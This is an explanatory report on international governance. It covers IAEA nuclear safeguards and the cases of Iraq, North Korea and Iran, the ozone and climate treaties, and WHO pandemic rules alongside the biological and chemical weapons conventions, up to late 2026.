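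Inspectors therefore supplement the arithmetic with seals that reveal whether anyone has opened containers or equipment, and cameras that record movements between visits. Plants that handle bulk plutonium also take stock more often than once a year. The agency sets deadlines for detecting a loss according to how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

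All of this concerns what a country has declared. If the agency suspects undeclared activity, it can ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it has very rarely done so. Countries that adopt the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the board approved in 1997, must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as enrichment centrifuges. They must admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and let them swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is now in force in more than 140 countries.

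If IAEA inspectors find a breach, the director general informs the board. If the board concludes that a country has not complied, it calls for a remedy and reports the case to the Security Council. The agency can suspend its own assistance but cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a site. Action by the Security Council is subject to the veto, which Baruch had wanted to remove.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

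In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. Eight of these, the five that the NPT recognises plus India, Pakistan and Israel, never gave them up under the treaty. The ninth, North Korea, joined the treaty and then left. Many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one, so the gap between Kennedy's figure and the actual number is a poor measure of what safeguards achieved, and individual cases are more informative.

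South Africa built six bombs from uranium enriched in a plant outside safeguards. Its government dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting in neighbouring Angola wound down and apartheid neared its end. It joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors then went through years of production records to check that no material was missing. The inspectors did not bring about the decision to disarm, but their work gave other countries a reason to believe that South Africa had done so.

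Iraq exposed the system's greatest weakness. It was an NPT member, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that Iraq had never shown them. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol. Inspectors used their wider powers to dismantle the programme, and in March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American searchers afterwards found no revived programme either.

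In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating but could not stop it. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and the agency demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only urged compliance. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions after that test, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

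### Iran, with inspectors and without them

Iran hid parts of its enrichment programme until an opposition group revealed them in 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually close monitoring, and the Council lifted the sanctions.

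The 2015 negotiators also found a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and declared the sanctions restored. Russia and China could not veto the restoration, but they refused to recognise it.

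By then the agreement had broken down. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits and reduced the agency's access. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the enrichment plants.

Shortly before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to this uranium. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and in the most recent quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Nuclear sites came under attack again in a war that began on 28 February 2026.

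Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow but cannot discuss monitoring under the threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador told the board in November that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

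In 1946, Stalin's government feared that inspections would help an enemy choose its targets. Iran can now make a similar argument about sites that its enemies have bombed. The four Western powers on the board reply that inspectors are ready to return and face no technical obstacle. Whichever side is right, the bombing damaged the plants and ended the agency's continuous record of the most dangerous material.

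### Did alliances do the work?

A rival explanation is that alliances and nuclear deterrence limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because the United States promised to defend them. When South Korea and Taiwan began work that could have led to weapons, American pressure did more than inspections to stop them, since both depended on the United States for their security. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies. On this view, most governments joined the NPT because they had already decided not to build a bomb, so the number of members is very weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

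The explanation fits several countries that did build nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all faced enemies without an ally they could fully trust. But Britain and France built bombs despite American protection. American secrecy contributed to Britain's decision. Goldschmidt recounts that Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries in 1946, and Britain decided a few months later to make its own weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons research even though it belonged to no alliance. Argentina and Brazil, which had each pursued sensitive nuclear technology outside the NPT, created a joint inspectorate in 1991 so that each could see what the other was doing.

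The two explanations also depend on each other. An ally that threatens to withdraw its protection needs to know when a secret programme has begun, and countries that would rather not build bombs need evidence that their neighbours are not secretly building them. Safeguards can provide that evidence, but they do not remove the reasons for wanting a bomb. Goldschmidt thought that no inspection system would stop a major power that believed its survival depended on having nuclear weapons.

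### The arsenals in 2026

The IAEA has never controlled the great powers' weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, mostly because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made agreements with each other and retired weapons on their own. The last of those agreements, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing, was never a party.

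This weakens the bargain behind the NPT, because countries without nuclear weapons renounced them partly in return for a promise of disarmament. The treaty's members normally review it every five years. They failed to agree on a final document in 2015, mainly over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. They failed again in 2022, when Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. The next review was scheduled for April and May 2026 in New York, within three months of New START's expiry and of the new war in Iran.

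Abolition has also become harder to verify. Goldschmidt points out that the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and could hardly have hidden a significant number of them. A country that has built thousands could hide some, and inspectors could not be sure of finding them.

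## Why did the ozone treaty work better than the climate treaties?

Nuclear safeguards track a few materials that most countries have no use for. The gases that thin the ozone layer or warm the planet come from refrigerators, power stations and farms, so controlling them means changing ordinary commerce almost everywhere. For each problem, governments adopted a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. The ozone layer is now recovering, while greenhouse gas emissions remain close to their record high.

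### Vienna and Montreal

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could drift upwards and destroy this ozone. Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, while scientists still disagreed about how serious the damage was. The convention committed governments to share research and cooperate but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported the steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole.

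The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added binding schedules. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1999. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer.

Those cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but the protocol gave its members a quick way to deepen them. A change to a treaty normally binds only the governments that ratify it, which can take years. Members of the Montreal Protocol can instead "adjust" the schedule for any chemical already on the list, and the adjustment binds all of them about six months after the UN notifies them. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. They have always reached consensus, but a country that holds out knows the rest could outvote it. By 1992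 the members had replaced the goal of halving CFCs by 1999 with an almost complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical to the list still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The protocol also forbids members to trade the listed chemicals with non-members, or to import products containing them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. The ten-state example lacked this kind of penalty, which hurts the country outside more than the countries inside. The penalty also grows with each new member, since non-members have fewer countries left to trade these goods with.

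Penalties alone would have been hard on poor countries that had caused little of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on its executive committee, so neither group can control it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for this help.

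Countries report their own production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and nobody has a general right to inspect their factories. But scientists can measure these chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although governments had declared almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

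The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) credits the protocol with ending more than 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. Every country has ratified it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, under present policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. One small hole is weak evidence of recovery because the size varies with the weather. A better sign is that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

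### The climate convention, Kyoto and Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Its members meet every year at a conference of the parties, or COP. The convention set industrial countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

The members of the climate convention have never agreed on how to vote. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority decisions at the first conference in 1995, and every conference since has used draft rules that leave out the voting rule. Almost every substantive decision therefore needs consensus, which roughly means that nobody objects strongly enough to stop the chair from declaring it adopted. Chairs overrode Bolivia in 2010 and Russia in 2012, but overriding a large group would be much riskier. Papua New Guinea and Mexico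 proposed in 2011 to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort, but the members did not adopt the proposal.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came closest to copying Montreal's binding schedules. Industrial countries promised that their combined emissions would average about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and opposition in the United States centred on the exemption of China and India. President Clinton signed the protocol, but the Senate never voted on it and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

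The Kyoto Protocol penalized a country that missed its emissions target by requiring it to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could ask for an easier one or refuse to take one. Canada left the protocol in 2012 after its emissions had risen far above its target, and faced no penalty. The countries that stayed met their targets as a group, helped greatly by the collapse of heavy industry in Russia and eastern Europe after 1990.

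The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country must submit a new pledge every five years, more ambitious than the last, and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged. The members also review their collective progress every five years. A committee helps countries that fall behind on their procedural duties, but it cannot punish them.

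| | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Members together | Members together | Each country for itself |
| Who must meet them | All members, with later dates for developing countries | Industrial countries that ratified | Nobody, though all must pledge and report |
| How they tighten | Adjustments bind all members | Countries must accept new targets | New pledges every five years |
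| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals and some products | None | None |

The Paris Agreement gained wide participation by requiring less of its members. By November 2026, 167 members had submitted new pledges, according to *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) conference in Antalya, Turkey.

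The conference never adopted that draft. The EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours because it did not refer clearly to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation. They say many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. The members did adopt decisions on adaptation, technology and other matters. They also failed to reach consensus on an agenda item about how the convention makes decisions, so they postponed it to the next conference.

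### Who approves the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 1988, assesses published research for governments and does none of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors, whom the panel does not pay. The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second draft to experts and governments, and they respond to the comments in writing.

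Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend to make sure the wording stays consistent with the underlying chapters, which the delegates accept as a whole without rewriting.

A government cannot easily dispute a finding at a climate conference after its own delegates have approved it. The drawback is that delegates can remove material they find awkward. In 2014 they removed one summary's charts of emissions grouped by countries' income, though the material remained in the longer report.

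The scientists who assess the ozone layer finish their summary without this kind of government approval. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, lists a five-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026 where the panel is due to review the latest summary. The Montreal Protocol also has a separate technology panel. Many of its members come from the industries that use the chemicals, and it tells negotiators which uses have a workable substitute and what the switch would cost. The IPCC assesses technologies too, but it is not allowed to recommend policies, and its cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

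### How far the pledges fall short

Global emissions in 2025 equalled 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2100 it will be about 2.6°C warmer if countries do everything they have pledged, and about 2.8°C warmer under current policies, according to UNEP figures in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

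UNEP has concluded that countries can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. In its most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions would have to fall 45 percent from their 2025 level by 2035, but the pledges add up to 11 to 15 percent. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year for this scenario and 6 billion for one that stays below 2°C. The 1.5°C scenario also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, or roughly eight years of emissions at the current rate, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

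Simon Stiell, the head of the convention's secretariat, says that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for "well over 4C" of warming (*UNFCCC's Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery (2026)*), compared with 2.6°C if every government kept its word. This comparison makes the Paris Agreement look more effective than it has been. The draft from Antalya attributes the figure of more than 4°C only to "some projections", and the 2.6°C assumes that governments keep their promises. Comparing the policies of 2015 with today's shows a smaller improvement. The Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, estimated in December 2015 that the policies of the time would lead to about 3.6°C, while UNEP's estimate for current policies is 2.8°C.

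It is also hard to say how much of that improvement came from the Paris Agreement. Solar and wind power have grown faster than forecast, mainly because they became cheap. National subsidies and Chinese manufacturing did much to lower their prices, and some of the policies behind this began well before 2015. The agreement may have encouraged governments and investors to go further, but we can't observe what would have happened without it.

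### Better rules or an easier problem?

A sceptic would say that ozone was the easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some states depend on the income from selling them.

The costs and benefits were also very different. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined in. The United States therefore had a reason to act whatever other countries did, like the state in the asteroid example. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared these figures with an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12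 billion in benefits. The Kyoto figures would look different today, because later research has generally raised estimates of climate damage and clean energy has become far cheaper. Still, these estimates help explain why American governments led the effort on ozone but refused to do so on climate.

But regulation was part of the reason cheap substitutes existed. Chemical companies had largely shelved their research on alternatives to CFCs in the early 1980s, when they thought new limits were unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. Once the protocol guaranteed a market, substitutes came faster and cost less than industry had predicted. Members could then tighten the schedule, which enlarged the market again. The adjustment rule would have been of little use without the substitutes, but the schedule probably made them arrive sooner.

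Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) provide close to a test, because governments have tried to control them under both the climate and ozone treaties. Companies adopted HFCs to replace CFCs because HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them together with carbon dioxide, so a country could meet its target without cutting HFCs, and world production kept growing. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which gives HFCs their own binding schedules, money from the Multilateral Fund and, from 2033, limits on trade with countries that have not joined.

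The Kigali Amendment has 164 parties, and WMO expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Emissions of the wider family of fluorinated gases were still rising in 2025, because old equipment keeps leaking for years after factories stop making the gas.

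HFCs had the same effect on the climate under both treaties, so the rules seem to have made a real difference. But HFCs were a favourable test case, because they come from the same concentrated industry as CFCs, which already had experience of replacing one refrigerant with another. The results are good evidence for regulating other industrial gases this way, but much weaker evidence that similar rules would work on coal and oil. Kyoto shows that binding targets alone are not enough, because the largest emitter at the time could stay out without penalty.

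### The United States leaves

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the climate convention, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. His list did not include the ozone treaties. No other country has announced its withdrawal from the climate convention, which any member may leave on a year's notice once it has belonged for three years. The formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), dates the American notification to 27 February 2026, so the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. The country had already left the Paris Agreement, for the second time, in January.

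American law is less clear, because the Constitution does not say whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that under the mainstream legal view, a president can withdraw alone. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992 by 92 votes to 0. Some lawyers think that vote still stands, so a future president could rejoin and be a member again after 90 days. Joanna Depledge, a researcher on climate negotiations, thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and sees "no way back now".

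The formal exit changes little in the short run, because the US government had already stopped taking part. It sent no delegation to the last two climate conferences, did not report its emissions in 2025, and stopped paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, about 22 percent. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and other donors have offered to cover that share. The United States can still attend as an observer. Biniaz warns that the remaining countries may find it harder to agree without the United States, which often acted as a broker.

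The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so a government leaves by no longer attending. The United States has supplied about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions to the panel. American scientists still work on its next reports, and universities and charities pay for their travel, but the US government will have no say in the wording.

America's domestic policy matters more than the country's legal status. Anne Olhoff, the UNEP report's lead author, says the change in policy will probably add a tenth of a degree to warming by 2100. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

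The United States would still have some legal duties outside the treaties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested at the initiative of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that customary international law, which also binds countries outside a treaty, requires states to take diligent care to prevent serious harm to the climate. They added that each pledge under the Paris Agreement must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. A state that breaches these duties may owe compensation to other states that can show the breach caused their losses.

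Advisory opinions are not binding, though national courts can draw on them. A country can sue another before the International Court of Justice only if the defendant has consented in some form, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

### What a stronger climate body could change

Majority voting is the most obvious reform, whether in the convention or in one of the proposed world environment organisations. It would stop a few countries from blocking decisions, but those decisions might not be more ambitious. At Antalya, the countries that refused the final text wanted stronger language on fossil fuels. Under a three-quarters rule, the others might have outvoted them and adopted the weaker text.

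A better-equipped body could check countries' emissions itself. Outside researchers can already estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from energy fairly accurately if they have good data on its fuel use. Emissions from farming and forests are much harder to estimate, so an agency with its own satellites and analysts would help most there. It could catch false or missing reports, as the air monitors did with CFC-11, but it would have no power to make a government burn less coal.

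The ozone treaty's funding is harder to reproduce for climate change, which requires far larger sums. The treaty's expert panel estimated that its Multilateral Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). At the Antalya climate talks, governments could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change, which is only part of what developing countries are asking for. A new fund could distribute money more fairly or quickly, but it would depend on the same governments to provide it.

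Trade limits might do more, because they would give countries a reason to join. Montreal's trade ban covered a short list of chemicals and the products that contained them. Almost everything that countries trade takes energy to make, so a comparable ban for climate would cut off most commerce. The EU has begun with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods, and many developing countries object to it as a barrier to their exports. An international body could set common rules for measuring that carbon and decide which poor countries to exempt, but the large importers would still have to be willing to collect the charge.

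Shipping shows how hard that can be even when a body has stronger powers. The International Maritime Organization, a UN specialised agency, can adopt binding rules for ships by a two-thirds vote. In 2025, while its members were considering a plan to cut shipping emissions, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. The members then postponed the decision.

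## How well are pandemics and biological weapons governed?

A pandemic can begin with an infected animal, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Governments have built two separate systems for these dangers. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN specialised agency founded in 1948, deals with outbreaks whatever their cause. The Biological Weapons Convention, a disarmament treaty, bans the use of disease as a weapon. Neither authorises anyone to enforce safety in laboratories that do peaceful research.

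### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's members meet every year in the World Health Assembly. The Assembly's treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, but its regulations on the spread of disease bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations previously covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. After China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, the Assembly rewrote them to cover any serious health event.

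Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, a country must assess a worrying event within 48 hours of learning about it and, if it looks serious enough, notify WHO within another 24 hours. WHO can also ask a country about press reports and other unofficial information, and the country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. Countries had to build up their surveillance and laboratories by 2012, but only about a fifth said they had met the deadline.

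WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country but does not need its consent, and normally hears from a committee of outside experts first. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but countries face no penalty for ignoring them.

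In May 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first director-general to declare an emergency before the committee had met, over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The committee agreed two days later. By then, WHO (2026) had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund and counted 53 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones. There were already so many because the virus had been spreading undetected in a region at war, and a quick declaration could not make up for the lack of surveillance.

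### The reviews of 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from online reports on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, after several laboratories had sequenced it. Officials confirmed only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to declare an emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January.

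An independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, reported to the Assembly in 2021. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, and that the regulations slowed WHO down by making it depend on governments to confirm what was happening. The panel was at least as critical of what governments did next, calling February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see how bad the disease would be. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it. A separate committee reviewing the regulations also put much of the blame on countries that had never fully carried them out.

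The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also proposed a fund of $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness, and thought membership fees should cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget. At the time, fees made up only about 16 percent of WHO's budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors usually reserved for their own priorities.

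In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise their fees in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31. In 2024 they amended the health regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025 (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*). Members did not give WHO the right to investigate an outbreak without the host government's permission.

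### A test of reform: the Pandemic Agreement

Members also spent three years negotiating a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Slovakia forced a vote in committee in May 2025, saying the agreement violated national sovereignty. 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained. The Assembly adopted the agreement the next day.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) requires each party to draw up and carry out plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including laboratory safety measures, but only "subject to the availability of resources". Each party must also adopt policies on attaching conditions to public research grants so that poorer countries get timely access to the resulting products, and must report regularly on what it has done. A future body will review these reports, but it must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration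 only if both sides agree. The agreement also says that it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

Earlier drafts would have required more of countries. The first full draft, in 2023, would have committed each country to spend at least 5 percent of its current health expenditure on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. The United States and the European Union sought strong duties to monitor disease, according to GHTC (2025), an American coalition that campaigns for global health research. African countries objected that they could not afford these duties, and they never got a firm promise of money. Greenup and colleagues trace how negotiators began adding exceptions in mid-2023. The negotiators also failed to agree on a permanent scientific body.

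The talks almost failed over technology transfer. At one point during the Covid pandemic, rich countries had given 133 vaccine doses per 100 people while the poorest had given 4, and vaccine makers mostly refused to share their know-how. Developing countries wanted a way to compel them to share it. The final text instead refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as transfer that companies undertake willingly, though governments keep any rights they have under other treaties.

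These weaknesses came from limits on what governments would accept. The negotiators could already draw on WHO's staff, its legal power to adopt treaties and its nearly universal membership. The same governments would have had to agree on the powers of any new pandemic body.

### The missing annex

Countries cannot join the agreement yet. It opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

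Under the annex, countries where an outbreak begins would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its production available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

A country has most of its bargaining power before it shares a sample, because others can copy a genetic sequence once it is published. Indonesia used this power in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the vaccines made from them. WHO's members responded in 2011 with an arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising part of their output. The annex would extend this approach to other diseases.

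Developing countries therefore want users to accept binding terms before they get access. More than 80 states proposed model contracts in December 2025, and when talks resumed in September 2026, nearly every regional group that spoke called for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU and other industrial countries reply that imposing full obligations on everyone from the start would slow research, burden small companies and lead users to get data elsewhere.

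*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the system each side proposed in July 2026. The African plan would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide. The EU plan would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Both sides accept a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and identifiers that link each sample to its genetic data. Greenup and colleagues doubt that anyone can trace billions of sequences from the country of origin to a finished vaccine. They suggest that companies should owe benefits when they sell a product rather than when they access a sequence, which would meet part of the EU's objection.

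Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex, and the Assembly gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement, though the Brazilian ambassador reported significant progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March. Even if members adopt the annex in May 2027, ratification could take years.

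### WHO without the United States

President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing its handling of Covid and American payments he considered unfair. The exit took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest government donor, providing roughly 15 percent of its budget, and it left without paying its fees for 2024 and 2025. The loss came during a funding crisis across the UN. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and announced that it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff. The remaining members raised their fees by 20 percent, which covered only part of the gap.

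The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations and stayed out of the final pandemic talks. Some observers told Greenup and colleagues that its absence may have made other delegations more willing to compromise. But the country has one of the world's largest pharmaceutical industries, and it has been making separate health deals with African governments that include terms for sharing samples. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) notes that WHO's annex would not affect such arrangements. If enough countries share samples this way, manufacturers will have less reason to sign WHO's contracts.

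### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers new and engineered agents because it is defined by purpose rather than by a list of agents. The convention has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

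The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, thought such weapons had little military use and that verification was impractical. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members have used this procedure once, in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, which only Russia and China supported.

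The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors began to reveal the programme's true size in 1989.

Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created an organisation that could visit them and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, and that their visits would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never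 resumed.

The first American objection has some merit. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium a plant should hold with the amount they measure, but microbes multiply, so a small hidden sample can become a large stock. A vaccine factory also uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. Supporters of the protocol thought declarations and visits would make a large programme like the Soviet one harder to hide, though they did not expect to find every violation. Their claim seems reasonable. The second objection applies to any inspection of industry, and chemical companies have adapted to such inspections.

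### The chemical comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared military and industrial sites |
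| Inspections on suspicion | None | Any site, at a member's request |
| Who judges a complaint | Security Council | OPCW's members, who can refer it to the UN |

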